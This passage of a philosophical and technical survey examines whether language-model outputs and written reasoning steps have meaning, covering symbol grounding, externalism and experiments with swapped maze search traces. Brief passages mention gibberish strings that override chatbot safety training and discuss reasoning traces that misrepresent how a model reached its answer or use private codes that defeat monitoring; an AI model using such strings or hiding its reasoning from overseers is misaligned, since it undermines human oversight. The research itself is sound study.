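In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad built on Searle's argument. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. A person who already speaks another language might manage it as a codebreaker would, but a person with no other language would go from one meaningless string to the next forever. Millière and Buckner note that a model trained only on text seems to be in the same position, since it learns which tokens tend to accompany which others but has no contact with the things they stand for.

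Harnad proposed that only a basic stock of words needs a direct link to the world. Those words get their meaning from the ability to pick things out by the senses, and other words can get theirs from descriptions. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the phrase "a horse with stripes", and then identify the first zebra she sees. A text-only model doesn't meet this fairly modest requirement for any word.

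In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a paper on natural language understanding, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defined meaning as the relation between an expression and the speaker's communicative intent, or what the speaker wants to get across. Understanding an expression, in their account, means recovering that intent. They concluded that a model trained only on text can't learn this relation, because it receives the expressions without the intents.

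They illustrate the argument with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is excellent at spotting patterns and eventually predicts B's replies well. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes smoothly. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks B to build one, the octopus can get by with the sort of praise B used to send. Then a bear attacks A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus can't give a useful answer, because it can't connect the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to.

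Bender and Koller gave a similar plea for help to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and got nonsense. GPT-2 also failed to complete "three plus five equals", and they wrongly predicted that no model trained only on text could do such arithmetic. Two years later PaLM, trained only on text and computer code, solved word problems harder than the one about the eggs. Defenders of the octopus argument can reply that arithmetic turned out to be learnable from form. But if they say this after each success, they can no longer cite the octopus's failure with the bear as evidence, and have to rely on the claim that intents are unlearnable from text.

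That claim is also open to doubt, because people often learn about hidden causes from their effects. A writer's intended meaning affects which words come next, so a model might predict words better by working out what the writer means. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, consider it plausible that models increasingly do this.

### Statistics in place of meaning

According to Millière and Buckner, Lisa Miracchi Titus argues in *Does ChatGPT Have Semantic Understanding?* (2024) that sensitivity to statistical patterns in text explains a language model's behaviour better than sensitivity to meaning does. People choose words for what they mean, so the patterns in their writing reflect meanings. For example, "thirty-six" often follows "three twelves are" because three times twelve is thirty-six. A system sensitive only to such patterns will therefore behave much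 like one sensitive to the meanings.

A thought experiment in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) supports this view. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistical patterns as English texts, training on them would plausibly give a model the same weights and output. The meanings therefore seem to make no difference to the model.

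However, a community probably could not write the same texts and mean something wildly different throughout, since people mostly write what they consider true or useful. Numbers leave especially little room for reinterpretation, because to keep every sum correct, the numerals would have to stand for things related to one another exactly as the numbers are. The word "eggs" leaves more room, because the same sentences might fit some other fragile object that people buy by the dozen. A model may therefore learn much more from text about what "36" means than about what "eggs" means.

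Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, which Mandelkern and Linzen retell for another purpose, is also a reason for caution. This imaginary planet is just like Earth, except that the liquid people there call "water" has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, speakers on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about their liquids, yet their words referred to different substances. Nobody infers that the word "water" was meaningless on either planet. So even if a word's meaning could change without any change in the speaker, it doesn't follow that the word is meaningless.

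The two explanations may both be true. A model trained to predict the answers to many word problems could do this efficiently by keeping track of quantities. Its sensitivity to the statistics would then result from its sensitivity to what the numerals stand for. Only evidence about a model's internal states can show whether it works this way.

### Borrowed meaning and the need for intentions

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's output could refer to things the model has never encountered. In their example, Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." This is false, since Kurt Gödel proved it. When Luke texts this to a friend, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence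 in the sand, the marks would not refer to anyone.

Luke differs from the ants because he got the name "Peano" from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. This account comes from Putnam and Saul Kripke. Philosophers call it externalism because it makes reference depend on facts outside the speaker's head. Similarly, a speaker who can't tell a beech from an elm still refers to beeches when she says "beech", because she defers to experts on which trees are beeches.

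If this is right, the sceptic has misdescribed the training data. A model is trained on forms that people have used to talk about particular things, and its word "eggs" may inherit its reference from their use. Mandelkern and Linzen say that this depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, which they leave open. They also distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything.

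Kripke held that a speaker borrows a name's reference only if he intends to use the name for the same thing as the person he heard it from, and models may not meet this condition. If he hears "Napoleon" and decides that it would suit his pet aardvark, he hasn't borrowed the name's reference. Mandelkern and Linzen think that an implicit intention to speak as others do would be enough, since small children can't have much more, and they leave open whether a model can have one. Millière and Buckner describe two bolder proposals, both published in 2025. Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention, because developers build it to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement and thinks that mechanical repetition can be enough, because people sometimes utter names involuntarily and still refer.

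Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that intentions do more than link names to their bearers. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, believes it is the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to mean that kind. Most people would still judge that she said something false, and only her intention can explain why. If a model has no intentions, nothing determines which kind of bat its sentence is about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to all words, since any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. They conclude that a model's output is strictly meaningless, like the trail of the ants. Readers give it an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, which is often a good way to learn something true.

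Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case that models lack such intentions is the mistaken claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat is meant. This is true only of the token's initial list, before attention updates it, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). After a question about flying mammals, the updated list for "bat" will differ from the one it would have after a question about cricket. This difference isn't an intention, but it lets the network distinguish the two senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still make the more general argument that the lists of numbers are themselves open to many interpretations.

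### Libraries and newly coined names

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses bibliotechnism, the view that language models are technologies for passing on what people have written, as libraries and printing presses are. On this view, only beings with beliefs, desires and intentions produce meaning of their own, and a model's output can have only derivative meaning. A photocopier seems a poor comparison for a machine that writes new sentences, but the paper first defends the comparison and then raises a new difficulty for it.

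They compare simpler programs to explain how a new sentence could borrow its meaning. One picks single words at random from human texts. Each word keeps its meaning, but the string as a whole has none, even if by luck it reads "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Another program replaces the name in a real sentence, which might give "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has thought it before, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

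Lederman and Mahowald think language models preserve something more demanding, the intelligibility of their training texts. Models trained on people's writing almost always produce text that makes sense, and models trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. On this account, a line about the eggs has meaning even if nobody has written it before. English* was aimed at this step. Hattiangadi and Schoubye contend that models respond to statistics that correlate with intelligibility rather than to intelligibility itself.

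Newly coined names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts under the new name. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was later executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so GPT-4 could not have borrowed the reference from earlier use.

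The reference might derive from someone else's intentions, such as those of the trainers, builders, user or reader. Lederman and Mahowald doubt all four. For example, the user's intentions can't be essential if the model would have written the same story about Robespierre in response to a prompt that another program happened to generate. They consider the reader's intentions the most promising, but a reader can also make sense of marks left by the wind.

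Lederman and Mahowald find it simpler to suppose that the model *intended* "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationism, a theory associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. For anyone who gives this theory some credence, coined names are therefore some evidence that models have intentions. The evidence is slight so far, since Lederman and Mahowald offer only one exchange about Robespierre and a proposed test with newly drawn pictures.

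Models often coin names in their written steps. A model may begin the egg problem with "Let N be the number of eggs left", and N has never before stood for the eggs in this problem. A defender of the library view could reply that "Let N be" is a human convention for introducing names, and that a model may borrow the power to name by reproducing it. The same might be true of "Marion Starlight", since the prompt asked for a new name and the model followed a familiar practice of supplying one.

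Even if this reply succeeds, it shows only that the steps get their meaning from human language use, not that the model understands them. Similarly, a photocopied proof is about numbers even though the photocopier hasn't proved anything.

### Meaning as a role among other words

In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a language model's words can mean something to the model itself. They rely on conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept gets its meaning from its connections with other concepts. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, though neither names a clear object. On this theory, the meaning of "thirty-six" includes its being one more than thirty-five and three times twelve. People reveal such connections when they write, so a model can learn them from text. The theory also holds that whoever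 has mastered a concept's role has grasped the concept, so a model that has done this is closer to understanding its words than to merely copying them.

Ned Block proposed a version of conceptual role semantics in 1986, but with reservations that Millière and Buckner apply to language models. He was unsure whether a concept's role is its content or only helps to determine it. Connections among symbols are also hard to relate to the conditions that make a sentence true, such as there being 36 eggs in the boxes. And Block's conceptual roles connected what a creature senses with what it does, whereas a text-only model has no senses or body.

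Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a similar objection even for the word "and", which doesn't name anything and so ought to suit the theory best. Its role is to let us infer "A and B" from A together with B, and each of them from "A and B". But an AND gate, an electrical component that gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high, has the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't determine whether a system is dealing with statements or with voltages. This is a good objection to identifying meaning with such a small pattern. It is weaker against a large network of connections, which fewer things will fit, although the example of the eggs suggests that some choice will always remain.

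Brandom (2025), in *Articulating the Structure of Reasons*, also holds that a sentence's content is its inferential role, though he defines that role by a speaker's commitments. Millière and Buckner think it is unclear whether the correlations a model learns by predicting tokens amount to such roles or only simulate them.

### Commitments that nobody undertakes

Followers of Brandom have used this doubt to argue against the models. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, grants that computers can in a sense draw conclusions and detect contradictions. But he says this shows only a disposition to make certain inferences, while meaning depends on rules that speakers take to be binding on themselves. In his later *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* (2026), he adds that human feedback in training doesn't change this, because the model still learns from it which words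 typically go together. On his view, a chatbot that gives reasons, answers a challenge or takes something back is simulating assertion. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, also turns to commitment and accountability, arguing that a model may refer successfully and still produce false or unstable claims.

On this view, a person who writes "3 × 12 = 36" in the egg problem is committed to accepting what follows from it, but a model that writes the same line isn't. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) applies the same standard to a short answer by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and asks whether the model's explanation gives reasons or only looks as if it does.

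Sambrotta's claim about training is too sweeping. DeepSeek's training scheme for its reasoning model rewards correct answers, however common or rare their wording, so it enforces a standard of correctness rather than frequency. A follower of Brandom can reply that training can shape a system to meet a standard without making the system answerable for meeting it. This is a better argument, but it hardly depends on the details of the training.

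Philosophers also disagree about what makes a speaker answerable. In the 2023 paper, Sambrotta says that we can hold a speaker responsible only if praise and punishment can matter to it, and that machines can't appreciate either. Understanding a sum would then depend on the capacity to suffer, or at least to care about blame. Sambrotta notes that other philosophers separate understanding from this capacity, among them Simonelli, whose *Sapience without Sentience* (2026) approaches language models from the same theory of meaning.

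Written steps are an awkward case for this argument because they often aren't assertions, even when people write them. Someone working on scrap paper may write "say it's 40", see that it doesn't work and cross it out, without owing anyone a defence of the line. Brandom could say that this rough work has content because the person makes and defends claims elsewhere. But then the model's steps need not be commitments either, and the argument depends on whether the model can make any commitments at all, for instance when it gives a user its final answer.

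### Feedback, images and tools

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that later training can connect a model's internal states with the world. They rely on a theory of representation, set out by Millière and Buckner, in which an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. These two conditions aren't enough to explain error. If flies usually trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees sometimes do, the state might mean "fly or bee", in which case a frog that responds to a bee hasn't made a mistake. The usual answer is that the state has the function of detecting flies, because detecting flies is how it helped the frog's ancestors survive.

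Training can give a model's states functions too. Predicting the next token seems to give them only linguistic functions, but developers also train chatbots on people's judgments of their answers, and people prefer factually accurate answers. Mollo and Millière argue that this training preserves internal states because they help the model get facts right, so the states acquire the function of tracking the world. If a model then writes that 41 eggs are left, the state that produced the answer can misrepresent how many there are.

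This is the most direct reply to the grounding problem because it concerns the model's internal states, not just the words it prints. It doesn't show that the model grasps meanings as a child does, since a frog's fly detector also meets the conditions. The function of these states may also be more modest than Mollo and Millière hope. If people reward answers that sound convincing, training may select states that track what convinces them. A program that rewards the answer 31 only compares it with a stored number, without checking any eggs. Lederman and Mahowald add that models without such feedback also produce text that seems meaningful. This is evidence against requiring feedback for meaningful *output*, but it leaves open what gives an internal state its function.

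Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world. A text-only model can acquire the right functions through feedback, and a model that processes pictures may have states that merely correlate with what the pictures show.

Some of the sceptical arguments are weaker, however, against the many current models that take pictures as input. These models are no longer in the position of the octopus or of Harnad's dictionary reader. A model that can pick out eggs in new photographs has at least part of what Harnad required for the basic stock of words, and it might learn other words by description. The English* argument is also much weaker, at least for words about visible things. If speakers of English* used "egg" for spoons, they would attach the word to pictures of spoons, and a model trained on those pictures would end up with different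 weights from one trained on English.

Bender and Koller also imagined a system that learns from all the Java programs on a public website without running any of them or seeing sample inputs and outputs. They argued that it couldn't learn what the programs do. Developers now run models' programs during training and reward those that pass tests, and a model in use can often run its own code and read the result. This gives models the evidence that the imaginary system lacked, although it is evidence about what programs do, not about physical objects such as eggs.

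Searle's argument never depended on text. He considered putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, and answered that the man in the room would receive more symbols without knowing that they came from a camera. Harnad disagreed because he thought that sensing is not symbol manipulation, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The case of Sita and the bat doesn't depend on text either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do cite text-only training as one reason why models lack intentions. That reason doesn't apply to a model that takes images, but their claim that meaning requires intentions is unaffected. A camera wouldn't satisfy Sambrotta either. A model that looks into the boxes and counts 31 unbroken eggs has better evidence for its answer, but he would still ask whether anyone can hold it to what it says.

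## The view that written steps help as tokens, whatever they say

A model may answer more accurately after writing "3 × 12 = 36" even if the line's meaning has nothing to do with the improvement. The man in Searle's Chinese room needs his scrap of paper because of the number on it, although he can't read the number. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, instead questions whether the meaning readers find in a model's steps explains why the steps help.

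Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) set out this view in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They accept that writing steps improves answers on many tasks. They argue that the steps need not mean anything to a reader to have this effect, which is a weaker claim than that the steps never mean anything. Models learn from human writing, in which people often show their working, so they produce text that looks like working. When a passage makes sense as reasoning, this may be a lucky by-product of the training data. The group expects this resemblance to fade as developers train models more heavily on right answers alone.

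Kambhampati and his colleagues' best-known example is the word "aha", which DeepSeek's developers had singled out in their model's steps as a sign of sudden insight. A person who says "aha" is reporting a change that has already happened. Kambhampati and his colleagues point out that after a model writes it, the next pass through the network differs from the previous one only in having one more token as input. They are right about the mechanism, but that doesn't show that the word is meaningless. The pass that produced "aha" had its own internal state, which may or may not have registered a mistake, and we could only find out by examining the network.

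The group also argues that no theory connects the meaning of the steps with the answer, beyond the fact that earlier tokens change the probabilities of later ones. But that fact would hold even if the steps worked through their content. The group is right to put the burden of proof on anyone who claims to know what the steps do, but its argument doesn't settle whether their meaning matters.

They exempt the commands a model sends to a calculator or a search engine, because those have to make sense to the program that receives them. They also don't object to research into how the steps help the model itself. They object, for a practical reason, to treating the steps as an explanation for the user. In an experiment by members of the group, people who couldn't check an answer themselves accepted wrong answers more often when they saw the model's steps, or a summary of them, than when they saw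 the answer alone. That is a good reason to check the solution and not just the steps, even if models did use the content of what they write.

### Approximate retrieval

If the steps don't help by being reasoning, something else has to explain the improvement. Kambhampati's explanation starts from an idea he proposed before reasoning models existed, in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), that language models do "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which either finds a stored record or doesn't, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word. It can therefore write sentences that nobody has written before, and it can also garble a text that appeared many times in its training data. On this account, a model that solves the egg problem is reassembling a familiar kind of solution, multiplying and then subtracting, with new numbers.

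He compared the difficulty of telling retrieval from reasoning with a job interview. Interviewers may once have learned how a candidate thinks by asking "Why are manhole covers round?", but now they mostly learn who has studied lists of interview questions. To tell the two apart, his group tested GPT-4 on Blocks World, a standard planning exercise about stacking blocks. GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30% of the problems. When the researchers replaced the names of the objects and actions with unrelated ones, its performance collapsed, although the problems had the same structure and ordinary planning software solved them as easily as before.

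GPT-4 is an old model, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can do. It does illustrate the hypothesis's prediction that success should depend on how closely a problem's wording resembles the training text.

By 2026 Kambhampati had extended the idea to reasoning models. He told Quanta Magazine that approximate retrieval lies between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching, and that written steps add text to the model's input that makes a good answer easier to retrieve. He compared this to mumbling to jog one's memory. Someone trying to recall a name may mutter half-related words until it comes back, and it hardly matters which words bring it back. Kambhampati added that related words may help more. This qualification is significant because "thirty-six" has an arithmetical relation to the answer of the egg problem that "aha" lacks.

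Kambhampati and colleagues give a more abstract version, which they label speculative. Let T be the problem and A some added text. For a given model, there may be an A such that

P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

Training on right answers would then teach the model to produce a helpful A for each T. The formula doesn't require A to be readable, and in some known cases it isn't. For example, attackers have found strings of gibberish that override a chatbot's safety training when added to a request. But a line that helps because of its meaning also satisfies the formula.

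Kambhampati also argues that a model trained the way language models are would find it much harder to describe its reasoning step by step than to guess the solution. This is plausible for a full report of what the network does. But writing "3 × 12 = 36" does part of the calculation and leaves an easier part for later, and a model could do that without being able to describe its own workings.

The main weakness of approximate retrieval is that it is hard to say what would count against it. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open problem in geometry that had no existing solution to retrieve. Kambhampati acknowledges the achievement and suggests that models combine pieces of familiar reasoning into a result that someone can then verify. That may be true, but people also solve new problems by combining familiar steps. Chomsky complained that Skinner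 could always name a stimulus after hearing the remark. A defender of approximate retrieval is in a similar position if they can always name a pattern after seeing the solution. Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval a working hypothesis. The group's claim about written steps doesn't depend on it, and they have experiments to support that claim.

### Search traces from the wrong maze

A commercial model's reasoning steps run to many pages of loose English, and there is no agreed way to judge whether they are correct. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Beyond Semantics* by training small models on steps that a program can check.

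The task is to find a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. The model reads the positions of the start, goal and walls, and has to output a path. The path counts as correct if every move goes to a neighbouring free cell and the last one reaches the goal, even if a shorter route exists.

For the steps, the team used the records of a classic search algorithm called A\*. The algorithm keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells that it has finished with. It scores each open cell n by

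f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the distance to the goal in columns plus rows, ignoring walls. Suppose a cell at column 7, row 3 is 4 moves from the start, and the goal is at column 10, row 5. Then h is 3 + 2 = 5 and f is 9. The algorithm always explores the open cell with the lowest f next, and stops when it reaches the goal. Every time it adds a cell to the open list it prints a line such as "create 7 3 c4 c5", and when it moves the cell to the closed list it prints "close 7 3 c4 c5". The full printout is the search trace, and it plays the part of the written steps.

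A program can check any trace a model writes by replaying it. It rejects the trace at the first malformed line, move into a wall or to a cell that isn't adjacent, or attempt to close a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace that never reaches the goal or that leads to a different path from the one the model then gives.

The models had about 380 million weights and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. They started from random weights, so they had never seen English. The team trained some of them on 500,000 loop-free mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, and others on 500,000 grids with randomly placed walls. Each example contained a maze, its search trace and the correct path. In a second version of each training set, the team shuffled the traces among the mazes, so each maze kept its correct path but the trace before it described a search through a different maze, with a different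 start and goal.

The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes that each model solved. The depth-first mazes have long corridors and no loops, and the caves have open chambers and looping passages. Neither kind appeared in training.

| Training examples | Same kind of maze as in training | Depth-first mazes | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free mazes, path only | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Loop-free mazes, correct traces | 80 | 54 | 0 |
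| Loop-free mazes, swapped traces | 83 | 53 | 12 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56 | 20 | 62 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89 | 29 | 95 |

Among the models trained on loop-free mazes, those that learned to write a trace did far better than the one that wrote only the path, and it made almost no difference whether the trace came from the same maze or another one. With random walls, models trained on swapped traces did much better than those trained on matching traces. These models never wrote a valid trace, and they typically began exploring from a cell that wasn't the start, as expected of a search through another maze. The advantage also appeared when the team repeated the random-wall training from different initial weights, and the swapped traces did about as well when the team shuffled them differently. The table has no path-only model for random walls, so it doesn't show how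 much of the success there came from having a trace at all.

The models trained on correct traces also sometimes reached the right path after writing a faulty trace. This happened in about 2% of correct answers for loop-free mazes and 19% for mazes with random walls. The 2% figure suggests a closer connection between trace and answer than the loose one the group describes. In a separate test with a smaller training set, the connection weakened as the mazes got harder. The model solved only 16% of the hardest mazes, whose traces were longer than any in training, and nearly half of those solutions followed an invalid trace. A loop-free maze has only one direct route, so the model is unlikely to have found it by luck. Either the errors in the trace were harmless or the network worked out the route in a way the trace didn't record. The check is strict enough to make harmless errors common, since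 one garbled line among hundreds fails a trace.

The team then continued training with GRPO, the method used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rewarding correct answers and ignoring the steps. The accuracy of the model trained on random walls with correct traces rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. The accuracy of the model trained on loop-free mazes with swapped traces rose from 83% to more than 99%, though its traces remained invalid throughout. On many of their tasks, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues saw a comparable decline in how much the steps influenced the answer.

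The length of a model's written steps can reflect how unfamiliar a problem is rather than how much work it requires, although readers tend to take long steps as a sign of hard thinking. On loop-free mazes, the length of the model's trace had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the length of the A\* search (1 would mean that both put the mazes in the same order). On random-wall mazes, which this model couldn't solve, the correlation was 0.02. Given 100 grids with nothing between start and goal, the model solved 5 and often kept writing until it ran out of room.

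### Why an irrelevant trace might help

A swapped trace contains nothing about the maze the model has to solve, so its help may come from the extra computation the model does while writing it. As the model writes each token of the trace, its layers can attend to the maze, and when it later writes the path, it can attend to the internal states from all those passes. Training on correct paths could therefore shape these states to work on the real maze while the model prints a search through an imaginary one. This would be the "internalised" reasoning described earlier, and researchers have seen something similar with rows of dots.

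The traces may instead have helped during training. A swapped trace is irrelevant to its maze, but it is still a correct search through another one. Half a million such traces show repeatedly which cells are neighbours and how distances on the grid add up. A model that learns to predict them may pick up this geography and use it to find paths. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these explanations, but under both, the trace is a false account of how the model solved its maze.

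Another result complicates the claim that content doesn't matter. The team trained models on smaller sets in which only some of the traces had been swapped. Accuracy fell when a portion of the traces was wrong and recovered when nearly all of them were. The group concludes that a model needs a consistent pattern to fit, whatever the pattern means. But if it made no difference to a model whether a trace matched its maze, mixing matching and mismatched traces should have done no harm. A natural reading of the dip is that a model trained mostly on correct traces learns to rely on them and makes mistakes when they are unreliable, while a model that never sees a correct trace learns not to rely on them.

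### From small models to large ones

The maze models show that training on steps can improve answers even when the steps have nothing to do with the problem. A gain in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a model, whatever its size, is using the content of its steps. The maze results don't establish how often large models ignore that content, and there are reasons to expect large models to differ. The maze models encountered the token "create" only in traces, and in the swapped data those traces contained no information about the task. A model trained on human text has encountered many passages in which a number worked out in one line reappears in the next. In addition, no developer is known to shuffle the worked solutions in a training set on purpose.

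Valmeekam's team also ran the comparison on a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the search traces written out as English sentences. They report that the results are largely consistent with those of the small models, but the figures seem to differ. The version trained on paths alone solved 99.7% of new loop-free mazes, so traces could add almost nothing. On depth-first mazes, training on paths alone gave 78%, swapped traces 77% and correct traces 99%. On the caves, the model with no traces did best, at 62%, followed by correct traces at 53% and swapped traces at 38%. Swapped traces had done much better than no traces in the small model, but that advantage disappeared in Qwen, and on depth-first mazes correct traces clearly helped. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results preliminary and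 note that Qwen may have encountered maze problems before.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), who are members of the group, found mixed results in ordinary question answering. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, they fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on questions with two written steps. In one example, a list of facts gives the dates of a man's jobs, and the question is who else employed him while he worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The correct steps identify the relation in time ("during") and then quote the fact that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975, which answers the question. In the corrupted version, both the relation and the quoted fact are wrong, but the final answer is still right.

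On these questions about dates, the smaller Qwen model answered 64% correctly after training on wrong steps, 60% after training on no steps and 53% after training on correct steps. On questions people had typed into Bing, it scored 26% with correct steps, 20% with wrong steps and 3% with none. On a set of simple made-up stories, it did best with no steps. A larger Llama model, with 8 billion weights, did better on the date questions with correct steps (82%) than with wrong ones (79%), and slightly better still with none.

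Bhambri and colleagues rightly take this as evidence against the assumption that correct steps necessarily improve answers. It also supports an obvious reply to the group's broader position: a model can ignore its steps in one task and use them in another. Finding the right job in a short list is a simple lookup. A model that can do it directly gains little from writing the fact out first, so writing a wrong one can't do much harm. The experiments are most informative about tasks of this kind, and extending their findings to long calculations, in which each line depends on the one before, would require further evidence.

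The same paper reports that people found DeepSeek-R1's steps the hardest to follow, although training on them gave most of the models their best scores. A hundred participants each rated one of four kinds of steps. Asked whether the reasoning helped them see why the model reached its conclusion, they gave R1's steps 3.3 out of 5 and the tidy two-step version 4.9. The clearest steps for a reader may therefore not be the best ones for training a model. R1's steps could still have content, since a mathematician's rough notes are also hard for other people to follow.

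Every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine acknowledged that negative results from smaller open models may not carry over to the newest commercial systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI went further and said that the company's model reasons as a human would. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders can't check the claim while the company withholds the raw steps.

### Tokens as stored state

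In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) offer an account of what written steps are, whereas Kambhampati's group mostly argues about what they are not. Levy and colleagues ask the reader to imagine working on a problem in a room with a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, your memory resets to what it was when you came in. In each interval, you can read the board and add one word. You would soon start writing down intermediate results, perhaps in abbreviations that nobody else could follow, and leave out most of the thinking that led to them.

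A language model is in a similar situation, because its computation starts afresh at each token. If S₀ is the question, Sₖ the text after k more tokens and M one pass through the network, then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ followed by M(Sₖ).

Software usually saves the network's internal states to avoid repeating work, but the network could recompute them all from the text, so they carry no extra information. Levy and colleagues therefore call the visible string of tokens, rather than the network's internal states, the state of the process, in the computing sense of what a process must store to continue.

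They distinguish "reasoning tokens" from "reasoning text". In the egg problem, the reasoning text is the line "3 × 12 = 36" as we read it, a true statement about the number of eggs before any broke. The reasoning tokens are the same marks treated as input to the network's next pass, which may use them in any way it learned in training. We can check whether the text is true, but to learn what the tokens do, we have to study how the network uses them.

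A written result can help a model take the next step without recording how the model reached it. If a model writes "12 × 3 = 36" on the way to 31, the line would look the same whether the model recalled the product from memory or added 12 three times. The model may even have worked out 31 already without writing it down.

The reader may also assume that the model interprets the line as we do. Levy and colleagues use an example to show why this isn't guaranteed. A program computes a series of numbers, each from the ones before. It could store the true values 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, or it could add 10 to each, store 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, and subtract the 10 whenever it reads them. Both versions give the same final answer. A model that worked the second way would write "3 × 12 = 46" in the egg problem, read the 46 as 36, and answer 31. A teacher would mark the line as wrong and mistakenly call the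 answer a fluke.

### Whether stored state can mean what it says

Levy and colleagues go further than their argument allows when they conclude that a text for readers and a state for a machine are entirely different kinds of thing that happen to share the same marks. Suppose a shop assistant takes over a half-finished stock count, finds "36" on a slip of paper and continues from there. The slip stores the state of the count, and it is useful to her as state because it means that her colleague had counted 36 items. In the whiteboard room, too, the simplest note to leave yourself is often a plain statement of what you have found out.

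The steps would still have content even if the model habitually added 10. If it consistently writes 46 when there are 36 eggs, and consistently subtracts 5 from 36 when it reads 46, then it uses "46" to stand for 36. Wittgenstein's two friends who agreed to swap "cold" and "warm" were still talking about the temperature. The code example shows that a step may mean something different from what readers think it means. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to monitor a model by reading its steps, but it doesn't make the step meaningless.

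Some evidence suggests that the steps store intermediate results. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that stripping the steps of everything except numbers and symbols had little effect on models' accuracy. In the egg problem, a sentence like "so the boxes hold 36 eggs in total" would shrink to the sum. The researchers then replaced written numbers with special tokens that each held a whole number in a form people couldn't read. Models trained this way did even better at multiplying five-digit numbers, though they did worse on problems where the tokens had to hold larger values. So the number seems to matter, but it doesn't have to be written in a readable form.

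Models may still default to ordinary language. Levy and colleagues suggest that long training on human text could incline a model to store results in words that keep their usual meaning, since a private code would go against the patterns it has learned or require extra computation. Training that rewards only the answer encourages this less reliably because it permits any code that works, just as it permitted DeepSeek-R1-Zero to mix English and Chinese.

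This raises the possibility that the maze models trained on swapped traces had also learned a code, so that a search through the wrong maze somehow carried information about the right one. This is unlikely to have happened in the first phase of training, because the team had assigned the traces to mazes at random and the model learned to reproduce them as they stood. Nothing in that phase would have trained the model to make its choice of trace depend on the maze, so whatever it computed about the maze would have stayed in its internal states. In the later phase, which used rewards, the model wrote its own traces, and training made the ones that led to correct paths more probable. If some irrelevant-looking traces happened to make a correct path more likely for certain mazes, the model could have learned to produce them for those mazes. An experimenter could test for such a code by inserting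 a trace the model wrote for one maze before the path for another. Accuracy should drop if the choice of trace carries information, and stay about the same if the trace helps only by giving the model more tokens over which to compute.

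## The view that written steps express reasoning with content

When a model writes "3 × 12 = 36" in the egg problem, part of its internal state may already represent the number of eggs. The written line would then express that state, and later passes through the network could subtract 5 from the number. On this view, the step helps because of its meaning, and a reader who takes it to be about a quantity is right.

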